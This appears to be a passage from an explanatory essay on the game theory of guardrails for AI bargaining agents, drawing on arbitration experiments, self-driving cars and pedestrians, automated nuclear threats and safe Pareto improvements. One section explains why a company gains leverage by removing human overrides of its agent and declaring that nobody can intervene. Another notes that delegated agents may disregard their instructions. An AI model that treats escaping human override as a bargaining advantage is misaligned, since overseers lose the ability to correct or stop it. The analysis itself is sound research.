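With either the fee or the coin toss, holding is dominant, so an agent that cares only about its owner's payoff doesn't have to guess what the other will do. The same is true of the unreliable coin toss when it fails less than 10% of the time. These results therefore don't depend on the mixed equilibrium, though the results for higher failure rates do.

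Language models don't always choose the dominant move, though. In Cobben and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually cooperated with its copy, even though each would have gained by holding. But on average, the models did worse in the Prisoner's Dilemmas than in Chicken, so a guardrail that turns Chicken into a Prisoner's Dilemma might make many of them less cooperative. This evidence is indirect because the two games used different stories.

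Neither Payne nor Cobben and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues gave their agents a safeguard that replaces a clash with another outcome. Researchers could run a simple, direct test by giving models the same Chicken stories with and without a sentence explaining that a coin toss will settle any clash. For now, the best evidence comes from studies of people.

### The chilling effect of arbitration

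Some countries and states use arbitration in place of strikes. If a union and an employer can't agree, an arbitrator sets a wage that both must accept. Economists have worried since Stevens described the problem in 1966 that arbitration makes both sides less willing to compromise, which they call the *chilling effect*. Kritikos (2005), in *The Impact of Compulsory Arbitration on Bargaining Behavior*, attributes this to arbitrators' tendency to split the difference. If the employer offers a 2% raise, a union that asks for 10% gets 6%, while one that asks for 14% gets 8%.

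Arbitrators do seem to work this way. *Arbitrator Behavior in Public Sector Wage Disputes* (1987) found that they tended to split the difference between the final offers, with almost no evidence that they also relied systematically on the facts of the dispute. Kritikos describes Borchardt's controversial claim that German unions exploited this habit in the late 1920s by demanding far too much. According to Borchardt, the employers offered no raise, and the unions got half of what they had demanded.

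Kritikos tested the effect on 150 pairs of students, who took turns making offers on how to divide €13.25. From the third round, each new round cost the pair about 4% of the money. In one group, pairs had no arbitrator and got nothing if talks broke down. In another, pairs could spend about 4% of the money to call in an arbitrator, a graduate student who could impose any division. In a third, the arbitrator had to choose one of the two final offers, a procedure called *final-offer arbitration*.

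| | Negotiations that ended in a dispute |
|---|---|
| **No arbitration** | 8% |
| **Arbitrator free to choose** | 34% |
| **Final-offer arbitration** | 14% |

Disputes became four times as common when the arbitrator was free to choose, but they cost much less. Breakdowns without arbitration destroyed up to 8% of the money on average, while the arbitrators' fees came to little more than 1%. As in the marketplace that imposes an equal split for a small fee, holding is profitable, so bargainers trigger the safeguard more often but keep nearly all of the gain.

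Farber, Currie and colleagues (1992) found the same pattern in an experiment with a computerised arbitrator, where disputes were less frequent when they cost more. According to Kritikos, their dispute rate rose from about 11% without arbitration to about 34% with it. Bargainers knew they couldn't influence the computer's award, so an arbitrator who splits the difference can't explain the increase. Kritikos argues that when a random award gives each side half on average, asking for more than half is a dominant strategy. The reasoning is similar to that for the coin toss, where an agent has nothing to lose by holding.

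Real labour negotiations show a similar trade-off. *Collective Bargaining in the Public Sector* (Currie and McConnell, 1991) found that disputes over Canadian public-sector contracts cost less under compulsory arbitration than where workers could strike, but wages were higher. *Alternative dispute resolution*, the economist David Dickinson's review for IZA World of Labor, reports that disputes in Canada's public sector are more common under compulsory arbitration. Dickinson thinks any system that guarantees a settlement will probably lead to more disputes, because the parties lose less by failing to agree. He thinks this has to be weighed against the large losses from strikes that the system prevents.

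The effect doesn't have to grow over time. Kochan, Lipsky and colleagues (2010), in *The Long Haul Effects of Interest Arbitration*, studied police officers and firefighters in New York State, where the law requires arbitration. There were no strikes under arbitration, and negotiators relied on it much less between 1995 and 2007 than in the first three years after the law took effect. Other things changed over those decades, so it's hard to say why. But negotiators clearly can keep making their own deals with a safeguard in place.

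Dickinson describes a *narcotic effect* in laboratory results, in which people who have used arbitration become more likely to use it again. People who have been through a costly dispute are usually less likely to have another, but the experience deters them less when arbitration is available. A learning agent could have the same problem, since a safeguard prevents the crashes that would have taught it to yield.

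### A random safeguard in the laboratory

The experiment closest to the coin toss is in *Bargaining with random implementation* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2012). Two people each demanded a share of a sum of money. If the demands were incompatible, there was a given probability that a safeguard would pick one person at random to receive their full demand, with the other getting the remainder. If the safeguard failed, both got nothing. Anbarci and Feltovich varied this probability.

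When the safeguard almost always worked, people made extreme demands and seldom agreed. They still wasted less money overall, because the safeguard rescued most of the failed negotiations. The game favoured one player from the start, and a more reliable safeguard gave that player an even larger share, even though its random pick treated both sides alike.

The safeguard's reliability made little difference over fairly wide ranges, but at some points a small improvement changed behaviour sharply. A symmetric version of the game shows how this can happen. Suppose both players demand half, and one considers demanding everything. If the safeguard works, that player gets everything after winning the draw and half after losing it, or 75% on average. If the safeguard fails, the player gets nothing. Demanding everything does better than demanding half only if the safeguard works more than two-thirds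 of the time, so an equal split can persist up to that level of reliability.

For the Friday deal, where a failure costs $9,000, the same calculation gives a turning point of about 95%. Agents that can name any price could therefore keep to an equal split even when the safeguard works 90% of the time, which isn't possible when they can only hold or yield. Above that turning point, the safeguard would tempt both to demand everything. These figures assume that agents follow the theory closely, which people didn't always do. Anbarci and Feltovich's 2011 draft, *Bargaining with random arbitration*, reports that theory predicted the direction of the changes better than the exact results.

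### Can the fallback reward moderate demands?

In Kritikos's experiment, final-offer arbitration led to far fewer disputes than leaving the arbitrator free to choose any split, and about 80% of pairs split the money equally. The arbitrators always picked the offer closer to an equal split, so a bargainer who demanded 70% against a rival who asked for 55% could expect to get 45%. The greedier side still had a reason to compromise because arbitration would leave it with less than a moderate deal would.

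This depends on the arbitrator having a sense of fairness that bargainers can predict. Most laboratory studies use computerised arbitrators instead, and Dickinson reports that in controlled experiments final-offer arbitration usually leads to more disputes than ordinary arbitration. He blames overconfidence, since each side expects the arbitrator to prefer its offer. If the agents can only hold or yield, there is also no moderate offer for final-offer arbitration to reward, so both sides demand everything and the arbitrator's choice between them is no better than a coin toss.

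The timing of final offers also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration* by Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening (2024), one side knew more about the case than the other. When the two sides submitted final offers only after talks had failed, the dispute rate was 19 percentage points higher than when they exchanged offers first and then had a chance to settle. With the earlier exchange, disputes were about as common as with an arbitrator who could choose any settlement. A marketplace for software agents could use the earlier exchange by showing each agent the other's final demand and allowing one more attempt at a deal.

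A simpler remedy is to suggest a settlement before imposing one. Dickinson reports that non-binding suggestions reduce disputes in experiments, even when the arbitrator later ignores them. They correct overconfidence and give both sides an obvious settlement to agree on. But a suggestion doesn't change the payoffs, so a self-interested agent would still hold if holding is its dominant strategy.

### Forcing software agents to make a deal

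*Curiosity-Aware Bargaining* (Buron, Ductor and Guessoum, 2018) proposes a harsher fallback to discourage software agents from negotiating only to learn about their opponents. Each agent first tells a trusted third party its limit, the highest price it would pay or the lowest it would accept. If a deal is possible, the agents bargain for a limited number of rounds. If they fail to agree, the sale still goes ahead, but the buyer pays its limit, the seller receives its limit, and the community keeps the difference as a penalty.

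Neither agent gains anything from such a forced sale, so both prefer any agreement that leaves them better off. In simulations with 10,000 random draws for each setting, the full set of rules quadrupled the gains of ordinary agents, while checking beforehand that a deal was possible doubled them. But these agents lowered their demands by fixed formulas, so the simulations don't show what agents would do if they could refuse to lower them because a forced sale was coming.

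A forced sale of this kind on Friday would leave each company with nothing, the same as it gets by yielding to a holder. This is the worst point in the first table, where agents always hold and the companies gain nothing. Giving an agent that yields to a holder a little more doesn't help much. If it gets $100 and the holder gets $1,900, each agent in the mixed equilibrium still holds 90% of the time, and 81% of negotiations end in a forced sale.

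Agents can also manipulate the fallback through the limits they state. A buyer that would pay up to $10,000 but states a limit of $9,000 pays only $9,000 in a forced sale, which is better for it than yielding at its true limit. Buron and colleagues acknowledge that their rules don't prevent this. The main risk for the buyer is that the third party will find no possible deal and stop the negotiation before it begins.

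### Mediators that act before the clash

A mediator can also step in earlier, when companies choose their agents. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz argue that platforms should do this by restricting which agents companies may use, changing what the choices cost, or recommending a choice to each company.

In one example, two companies have to pick a format for their agents' messages, and both lose out if their choices differ. A mediator promises each company a bonus if it picks free-form language while the other doesn't. Free-form language is then the better choice for each company whatever the other does, so both pick it and the mediator never has to pay.

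A fine could do the same on Friday. If every agent that holds has to pay slightly more than $1,000, yielding becomes dominant, both agents yield, and nobody pays. The fine must apply even when the other agent yields. If it applied only after a clash, it would make the fallback worse, but agents would still hold whenever they expected the other to yield. The marketplace also has to distinguish an agent that is holding from one with a good reason to refuse the price, which is much harder outside a game with two moves.

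Madmon and Tennenholtz's third method resembles the coin toss that agents can hold through their messages, except that a mediator picks the winner and tells each side what to do. On Friday, the loser of such a toss yields only to avoid a crash. If the marketplace has promised to prevent a crash by imposing a deal worth $600 to each side, the loser does better by ignoring the result. A toss before the negotiation would therefore work only if the marketplace made its result binding.

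## What happens when only one side has a safeguard?

The marketplace protects both companies on the same terms, but a company can install a guardrail of its own. Suppose the seller's company sets its agent to yield automatically if both agents still hold at the deadline. The buyer's agent has no such guardrail and knows about the seller's.

| | Seller's agent yields | Seller's agent holds |
|---|---|---|
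| **Buyer's agent yields** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Buyer's agent holds** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 (was −9, −9) |

The buyer's agent now gets $2,000 by holding, whatever the seller's agent does, so it always holds and the seller gets nothing. The agents never crash, which raises the companies' combined average from $1,800 to $2,000. But the seller has given up an average of $900 per negotiation to prevent crashes that had been costing it an average of $90.

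The seller loses only because the buyer knows about the guardrail. If it were secret, the buyer's agent would still hold one time in ten, and the seller's agent could hold every time at no risk. The seller's agent would get $2,000 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise, or $1,800 on average. But the first time a buyer's agent held against it, the seller's agent would give way, which could reveal the guardrail.

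A safeguard that reduces its owner's losses without making it yield can instead lead the other side to yield. If the buyer has insurance that leaves it $100 better off after a missed Friday, its agent always holds and the seller's agent does best to yield. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) makes a similar point about heavy cars. In its model, the road user with more to lose from a collision yields more often, so an impatient driver may have good reason to buy an SUV, at least until other drivers buy them too.

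### When nobody can tell who has a guardrail

Now suppose the buyer's agent meets many sellers' agents, a share *r* of them guarded, and can't tell which. If every seller's agent holds, the calculation is the same as for a single agent whose manager may release it from its commitment, so the buyer's agent does better by holding only when *r* exceeds 9/11, or about 82%. Below that, the unguarded agents protect the guarded ones, because the risk of meeting an unguarded agent is too high for the buyer's agent to hold.

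This can work even if unguarded agents hold only some of the time. In the mixed equilibrium, guarded agents always hold, the buyer's agent holds one time in ten, and unguarded agents hold with probability (1 + *r*)/(10(1 − *r*)). This probability reaches 100% when *r* is 9/11. The table applies this arithmetic to the Friday payoffs.

| Guarded sellers | Unguarded agents hold | Crash rate | A guarded seller expects | An unguarded seller expects |
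|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 10% | 1% | – | $900 |
| **50%** | 30% | 1.5% | $1,800 | $900 |
| **80%** | 90% | 1.8% | $1,800 | $900 |
| **90%** | 0% | 0% | $0 | $0 |

Crashes become more common as more sellers install guardrails, until the buyer's agent starts holding firm every time and the sellers' agents without guardrails give way. Up to that point, a seller earns twice as much with a guardrail as without one, so each has a reason to install one, but if they all do, they all earn nothing.

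If the buyer's agent can recognise guarded agents, it holds against them from the start. Guarded sellers then get nothing, however few they are, and crashes fall in proportion as the number of unguarded agents falls. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) models a similar case, in which a cyclist at a zebra crossing can tell self-driving cars from human-driven ones. The cyclist always rides out in front of the self-driving cars, which always stop. In the paper's simulations, collisions became rarer as the share of self-driving cars grew.

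A trade magazine, ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, describes simulations with the opposite result, in which a mixture of self-driving and human-driven cars could cause more crashes during the transition. The models differ, so the results may conflict for several reasons. One possible reason, based on the Friday arithmetic, is that crashes can increase when people can't tell which cars will stop.

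### Pedestrians and cars that always stop

A self-driving car that brakes for anyone in its path has a one-sided safeguard. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), urban planning researcher Millard-Ball argues that pedestrians will take advantage of it. Today they usually let cars go first, even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose from a collision and the driver may be drunk or distracted. A self-driving car is never either, and it obeys the law. Pedestrians who know this can cross wherever they like, and cyclists can ride in the middle of the lane.

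Self-driving cars would then be slow in busy city centres, and people might walk or cycle instead. The cars could also exploit one another by cutting in front, since the other car will brake. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes two other futures that Millard-Ball considers. In one, cities put up fences and fine people who cross illegally. In the other, people turn down the automatic safeguard and keep driving themselves, because pedestrians still see human drivers as a threat and so these drivers get through town faster.

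Millard-Ball's argument is a thought experiment, and he told UC Santa Cruz's *driving change* that he hadn't tested it himself. But Camara and Fox cite a questionnaire and a video analysis that also suggest pedestrians may take advantage of such cars. Roboticists call the result the "freezing robot problem": a machine that gives way to everyone makes no progress in a crowd.

Physics limits how far pedestrians can go. Camara and Fox calculate the distance within which a collision is unavoidable as

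*vt* + *v*²/(2*μg*),

where *v* is the car's speed, *t* its reaction time, *μ* the grip of its tyres and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. With a reaction time of half a second and a grip of 0.7, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 21 metres to stop. Anyone who steps out closer than that is relying on a guardrail that can't work.

Some people may use the car's safeguard to harm its passengers, not just to delay them. Osório and Pinto (2019), in *Information, uncertainty and the manipulability of artificial intelligence autonomous vehicles systems*, imagine a car that always chooses the action that does the least harm overall. A malicious young man steps in front of it, knowing that it will leave the road and endanger its elderly passenger rather than hit him. He can do this safely only if he knows the car's rule and judges the situation as the car does. Making the car less predictable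 would deter him, but choosing at random sometimes leads to bad decisions, and people can work out a secret rule by watching what cars do.

### Keeping a small chance of not yielding

A car can regain some bargaining power if it doesn't always yield. Suppose a pedestrian saves *s* seconds by going first and would give up *c* seconds to avoid being hit. If the car refuses to yield with probability *t*, stepping out pays only when

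(1 − *t*)*s* > *tc*,

which means when *t* is below *s*/(*s* + *c*). In the Friday game, with a gain of 2 and a loss of 9, this is 2/11, or about 18%. A pedestrian has much more to lose. Someone who could save two seconds, and values not being hit at a million seconds, would wait if the car refused to yield just once in 500,000 times.

In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018) built this idea into a model called Sequential Chicken. A car and a pedestrian approach the same point at right angles, along paths divided into squares. On each turn, both choose at the same time whether to advance one square (slow) or two (fast). Each wants to get through quickly, but both suffer a large loss if they reach the crossing point together. They can't stop, swerve or signal.

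Each pair of positions leads to four possible next pairs. The model starts from the end, where either one side has passed or the two have collided, and works backwards. At each step it fills in a two-by-two payoff table with the values of the next pairs and solves it as a game of Chicken. The solution gives each side's probability of slowing down.

If both slow down, they stay level and are still heading for a collision. To avoid it, one has to slow while the other doesn't. The faster one then goes first and the contest is over. Until that happens, each side becomes more likely to slow down as the distance shrinks, and the probability approaches one half per turn. There is always some chance that they make matching choices all the way to the crossing point and collide, which gives the pedestrian a reason to let the car through.

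### A test with a real vehicle

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tried the model on a small self-driving vehicle that carries one person. Twenty-seven people each crossed its path 20 times. For safety, the vehicle's top speed was 0.2 metres per second, and participants had to put one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them by a similar amount. They read that the vehicle would sometimes let them pass and sometimes try to go first. An operator on board held down a switch that cut the power when released. If a crossing became dangerous, the operator would stop the vehicle and the participant would count as "dead".

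Soni and Fox recorded 572 moments of conflict, when the pedestrian and the vehicle would have collided if neither slowed down. The pedestrian slowed down immediately in 26% of them and eventually went first in 57%. To produce as many conflicts as possible, the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer after a pedestrian won and further away after one lost, so the 57% isn't a natural success rate.

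The pedestrians became more likely to yield as they got closer, much as the model predicts. In the last metre, nearly all of them gave way, whereas in the model they slow down only half the time. One likely reason is that real pedestrians can stop, which isn't an option for the model's players.

In the best fit to the participants' behaviour, a crash was only as bad for a pedestrian as losing three seconds. People in traffic would presumably give up far more time to avoid being hit, but these participants faced a very slow vehicle with someone on board ready to stop it. The three seconds may reflect how much they wanted to avoid an uncomfortably close approach, or failing a crossing, rather than a collision.

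The operator had to make three emergency stops. The participants involved all said they had been deliberately testing the operator and would not have been so aggressive without that safeguard. This is direct evidence of people pushing harder because they knew the operator would prevent a crash, though it comes from only three incidents and relies on the participants' own explanations of their behaviour.

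Earlier experiments had produced similarly low figures. Camara, Cosar and colleagues, in *Towards pedestrian-AV interaction*, had nine pairs of people play the game on foot, using cards to choose their speed, and found that they valued avoiding a crash at two-thirds of a two-second turn. In virtual reality, by contrast, Camara and Fox report that people would give up almost any amount of time to avoid a collision. A virtual car can't hurt anyone, but nobody was there to stop it either. (Soni and Fox describe the crash costs from all these earlier studies, including the ones in virtual reality, as lower than one would expect in real life.)

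A slow, safe experiment can show that people respond to distance and to the vehicle's movements roughly as the model predicts, but it can't measure how much they fear being hit by a car at normal speed. Soni and Fox also had no comparison group facing a vehicle that always yields, so their results don't show how much bargaining power the vehicle gained by retaining the threat. Running the same crossings with both kinds of vehicle, and telling participants which one they faced, would measure this without making anyone less safe.

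### Is it acceptable to keep the threat?

Someone who defends keeping the threat could argue that human drivers already pose a larger one. If a self-driving car did not yield once in 500,000 times, it would hit two of every million people who stepped in front of it, and few people would step out if they knew this. Crossing in front of a distracted driver may well be more dangerous.

However, the threat deters only people who know about it and notice the car. It doesn't deter a toddler who runs into the road or a blind person who misjudges the distance. A car that can't tell them from someone deliberately pushing in would sometimes hit them for no purpose.

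Planning a death is also different from failing to prevent one. Camara and Fox call it unethical to program a car to crash occasionally, and point out that the law might treat a resulting death as premeditated. Unlike a human driver who looks away by mistake, a programmer who writes in a one-in-500,000 chance of not braking has created that risk deliberately.

They therefore propose milder, more frequent penalties. A car could sound its horn, spray water or drive close enough to make a pedestrian uncomfortable. The same reasoning applies as to a crash, but a mild penalty has to be much more likely. If a pedestrian dislikes a close approach as much as losing three seconds, the penalty outweighs a two-second saving when the car imposes it every time, but not when it does so half the time, because the average penalty is then equivalent to only 1.5 seconds.

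Even these penalties raise legal questions. Camara and Fox say it's unclear whether a company may deliberately make members of the public uncomfortable, and compare this to the criticism Facebook received in 2014 for showing some users sad news as an experiment. A close approach may also lose its effect once people learn that the car always stops, since part of what makes it unpleasant is probably the fear of being hit. And it won't deter someone who enjoys blocking the road.

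The state could also impose the penalty. In Michieli and Badia's model, fining cyclists who ride out in front of a self-driving car makes it better for them to wait, so the car goes first without posing any additional danger. But the cars would have to watch the people around them closely enough to identify offenders.

### When a human can overrule the agent

The human operator on Soni and Fox's vehicle could override it, and companies often keep the same power over their bargaining agents. An override lets the company back out of its agent's commitments. If a manager can always step in before Friday's deadline, her agent can't make a credible threat, and an opponent that knows this won't concede, just as it wouldn't against an agent with an automatic safeguard.

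If the manager can also order her agent to hold, the override weakens the agent's promises too. Suppose both companies submit *split*, the program that yields to an identical copy. Just before the programs act, each manager can gain $1,000 by making her own agent hold while the other yields. If both managers do this, the agents crash. An override that can only make an agent yield avoids this problem but still leaves the agent open to threats.

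A company therefore has a reason to give its agent full authority and tell the other side that nobody can intervene. If the other company can still override its own agent, that company will yield. But if both have given up their overrides, neither will yield and both will end up with the worst outcome. Like closing a communication channel, giving up the override helps a company only if the other is unlikely to do the same.

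### Automated nuclear threats

Governments could face the same temptation with nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Dead Hand. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and it couldn't reach the country's leaders, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker. Dead Hand was meant to guarantee retaliation, but a state could also automate an aggressive threat to make it more believable, because a computer will follow its program even when a leader may be unwilling to start a nuclear war.

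In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether such threats would work on people in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened a nuclear strike if NATO responded with missiles or aircraft. In one version, Vladimir Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, a computer would launch automatically when it detected a NATO response. Members of the public read one version, while members of Parliament read both in random order.

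| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | Members of Parliament, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| **Did automation make a nuclear strike seem more likely?** | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No, about 39% either way |
| **Did it reduce support for defying the threat?** | Yes | No significant effect | Yes, by 9 points |

Automation made the threat more credible to the public, but it made them significantly more willing to back down only in the first survey. The politicians became more willing to back down without finding the threat more credible, which is hard to explain if automation works by tying a leader's hands. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less certain of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz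 and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest". In the first survey, 42% to 47% of the public still supported defying the threat, depending on the version.

The surveys provide only indirect evidence about overrides. In the first survey, respondents who saw the automated version read that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this sentence from the later surveys because a real system might well include an override. The public still found the automated threat more credible, so a threat may not have to rule out an override to gain credibility. But no version described an override that Putin could use. A better test would compare a system he could override with one that nobody could stop.

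All the participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat and, in the automated version, that the system was switched on. In a real crisis, this would be the hardest part to establish. A government wouldn't reveal the system's code, because an enemy could search it for weaknesses. It would also have a reason to bluff, since announcing a system that didn't exist might frighten its opponents without the risk of an accidental launch.

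Some governments have promised to keep humans in control. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* mentions a US law that calls for a human role in nuclear decisions, and an agreement in late 2024 between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear war. Schwartz and Horowitz favour a binding treaty among more of the nuclear powers, though they doubt that anyone could verify compliance. A state that automated its weapons to coerce others would at least have to say so, because a secret system can't frighten anyone into backing down, but its opponents couldn't be sure the claim was true.

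## Can the damage be limited without inviting harder demands?

Guardrails backfire when agents respond to a milder crash by holding more often. If the agents kept bargaining as if a crash still cost $9,000, the guardrail would reduce the damage without backfiring.

The table compares both responses for different fallbacks in the Friday game.

| Fallback for each company | Each expects if agents adjust | Each expects if agents still hold 10% of the time |
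|---|---|---|
| **−$9,000 (no guardrail)** | $900 | $900 |
| **−$1,000** | $500 | $980 |
| **$0** | $0 | $990 |
| **$1,000** | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agents won't show this restraint by themselves. If a crash costs the buyer $1,000 and the seller's agent holds one time in ten, the buyer's agent can expect $900 from yielding and $1,700 from holding. So each company has to commit its agent beforehand to bargain as if a crash would still do its full damage.

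In economics, a Pareto improvement is a change that helps somebody and hurts nobody. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. The agents don't have to agree on a fair price first or predict who would have won.

### A dispute over a desert

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the concept. In the paper's Demand Game, two countries want the same desert, with oil under it. Each government leaves the decision to a commission whose judgment it trusts more than its own. A commission can send the army to claim the desert, or keep the army at home for defence and let the other country have the desert. The payoffs are the same as in the Friday game, except that each country loses 3 in a war instead of 9.

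A country can also choose to have no army, and can then either claim the desert or give it up. If both countries claim it and neither has an army, there is no war and each gets 1. But a country without an army loses 5 to a country that has one, so neither commission would disarm alone.

Oesterheld and Conitzer propose that both governments forbid armies and tell their commissions to treat a clash without armies as a loss of 3. The commissions then face the same choice with the same payoffs as before, but a clash no longer harms the countries. Each government's instruction applies only if the other gives the matching one. Without this condition, one government could send its army and gain 5.

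The governments need only two assumptions about how commissions behave, even if they don't know how often the commissions will clash. The first is that a commission never chooses an option if another is better whatever the other side does, and that removing such options doesn't change its choice. The second is that commissions play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the moves. The commissions then clash under the new instructions exactly when they would have gone to war under the old ones, and in those cases each country gets 1 instead of −3. In the mixed equilibrium, the old instructions would lead to war one time in 16, and the new ones would raise each country's average from 0.75 to 1. If the commissions would have gone to war more often than that, the countries would gain even more.

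The assumption about names is the most worrying. A commission knows that a clash without armies does its country no harm, and if it cares more about the country than about its instructions, it will claim the desert more often. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the governments could pay their commissions according to the numbers in their instructions. In the Friday example, a company would have to train its agent to treat a missed deadline as a $9,000 loss even though the marketplace will step in, and the other company would have to be able to check that it had done so.

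Sometimes one side can limit the damage alone. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots share a resource and each works on one of two projects. The first robot has an incentive to steal the resource, so the second controls access tightly, which slows both down. The first robot's owner can commit it to not stealing while still choosing between the projects as if it were. The second robot then has no reason for tight controls, and the robots choose projects just as they would have before.

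Such an improvement can be hard to find. Under the two assumptions, even deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. The problem becomes much easier if the owners can give their agents new moves and attach any feasible payoffs to them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) take a similar approach in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*. The agents play a stand-in "token game", and the players translate its result into an outcome of the real one. On Friday, the agents could play for points, and the companies could agree that a clash in points means an equal split in money. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) consider someone, such as a marketplace operator setting rules, who chooses a game for others to play but can't tell which equilibrium they will reach.

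### Programs that renegotiate

Agents that can read each other's programs have another way to get the same protection. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes *renegotiation programs*. Each contains an ordinary bargaining program, called its default, and works as follows.

1. It checks whether the other side's program also renegotiates. If not, it runs its default.
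2. If both renegotiate, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If the result would be wasteful, it names a replacement that leaves neither side worse off.
4. If both programs name the same replacement, each plays its part in it. Otherwise, both do what their defaults would have done.

Suppose both companies' defaults would hold firm on Friday, causing a crash. If both programs specify the equal split as a replacement for the crash, both yield and each company gets $1,000. If the defaults would have reached a deal, the programs keep that deal.

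The replacement doesn't have to be friendly. DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two countries that would go to war over some territory, but could instead hold a lottery in which each country's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Each keeps the advantage its army would have given it, without fighting. The countries have to agree on what those chances are.

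A company has reason to choose such a program even if the other company might not. If the other side doesn't renegotiate, or names a different replacement, the program acts as its default would have, so the company loses nothing. If the other side names the same replacement, the company does at least as well as it would have under the default. This holds only if the other side doesn't punish a program for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues think such punishment is implausible, since the program behaves no differently from its default towards an opponent that doesn't renegotiate.

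### When the agents name different replacements

On Friday, the buyer and the seller would each like to replace a crash with a deal that gives their own side the whole $2,000. If each program names the deal its side prefers, the two deals don't match and the crash goes ahead. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem, and it looks much like the dispute that renegotiation was supposed to settle.

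DiGiovanni and colleagues address part of this problem by letting each program name a set of replacement outcomes it would accept. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap. The buyer's program can then demand a lot and still accept less if the seller's program refuses.

In the Friday game, suppose the buyer's program adds every outcome in which the seller gets $0 and the buyer gets anything from $0 to $2,000. The seller's program adds every outcome in which the buyer gets $0. The only outcome that both programs add is the one in which both companies get $0, as in the forced sale where the community keeps the whole gain. So even if the programs agree on nothing else, each company breaks even instead of losing $9,000.

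The general result guarantees each agent at least as much as it would get in the efficient outcome it likes least. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome would help one side without hurting the other. On Friday, the buyer's least favourite efficient outcome is the seller taking everything, so the buyer is guaranteed $0. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* gives the example of mutually assured destruction. If both sides would rather give in to any demand than be annihilated, the result rules out annihilation.

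The amount is low because the other side would have a reason to insist on a clash if the fallback were better for it than yielding. If the buyer's program offered the seller $100 after a clash, the seller might also remove the buyer's favorite replacements from its own list.

The additions also have to depend on the other program. Otherwise, the shared rule might pick the break-even outcome when the agent would have got something better. With this condition, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that an agent never expects to lose by making the addition, whatever else its program does. If both agents make the addition, both get the guaranteed amount.

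The proof allows agents to have mistaken beliefs about each other's programs, as long as each chooses the best program given those beliefs. But it does need several other things. The agents must commit independently of each other, every commitment must be perfectly credible, and both sides must know all the payoffs. They must also prefer the more accommodating program when two programs are equally good for them, and believe that the other side won't respond to the addition by becoming less accommodating. The shared rule has to be one that never makes an agent worse off when both sides add outcomes that are at least as good for both. (Agreeing on the rule shouldn't reopen the dispute, because an agent that dislikes it can adjust its list to get the same result.)

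Even then, the guarantee may leave a lot of money unclaimed. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that agents can hold beliefs that satisfy all these conditions and still never get more than the guaranteed amount. On Friday, the companies would avoid losing $18,000 between them, but might miss out on the $2,000 they could have shared.

The published version also has a flaw, which Lukas Finnveden pointed out and DiGiovanni reports in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026). The program offers its fallback to any opponent that uses the same kind of renegotiation, however aggressively it does so, and such an opponent has little to lose by demanding more. In the Friday example, if a clash costs nothing, a seller's agent that always holds against a buyer's agent that holds one time in ten averages $1,800, twice what it would get by yielding. DiGiovanni thinks the program could offer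 the fallback only to opponents that don't bargain harder because of it. He says this repair seems straightforward, but he hasn't yet confirmed formally that it works.

### Will agents raise their demands beforehand?

A safe Pareto improvement leaves the original demands unchanged, but it may affect how a company chooses them. A company that knows its agent will never really crash may tell it to hold more often from the start. Economists call this *moral hazard*, as when a driver takes more risks because he has insurance.

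Suppose the fallback is worth $0 and the seller's agent holds one time in ten. If the buyer's company responds to the fallback by making its agent hold every time, the seller gets nothing. The seller would have done better to refuse the fallback if that had kept the buyer's agent holding only one time in ten. So each side has reason to accept the fallback only if accepting it doesn't lead the other to demand more. DiGiovanni proposes two ways to make this condition precise.

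*Participation independence* means that an agent makes the same demands whether or not the other side takes part in the improvement. A buyer's agent satisfies this if it holds firm one time in ten against every seller, protected or not. The seller then loses nothing in bargaining by taking part. In the setting that DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé studied, the condition is met automatically because the agents choose their programs independently and the programs keep their original demands.

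*Foreknowledge independence* means that an agent makes the same demands it would have made if it had known, before setting them, that the other side would not take part. The hypothetical change is in what the agent expects, whereas in participation independence it is in what the other side does.

An agent can satisfy participation independence and still fail the stricter test. Suppose the buyer's company expects nearly all sellers to take part, so it gives its agent a 50% chance of holding against everyone. Because the agent treats all sellers alike, its demands don't depend on whether a particular seller takes part. But the company would have kept the rate at 10% if it had expected sellers to stay out. The table shows what a seller can expect if its own agent still holds 10% of the time and the fallback is worth $0.

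| | Seller takes part | Seller refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer's agent holds 10% of the time** | $990 | $900 |
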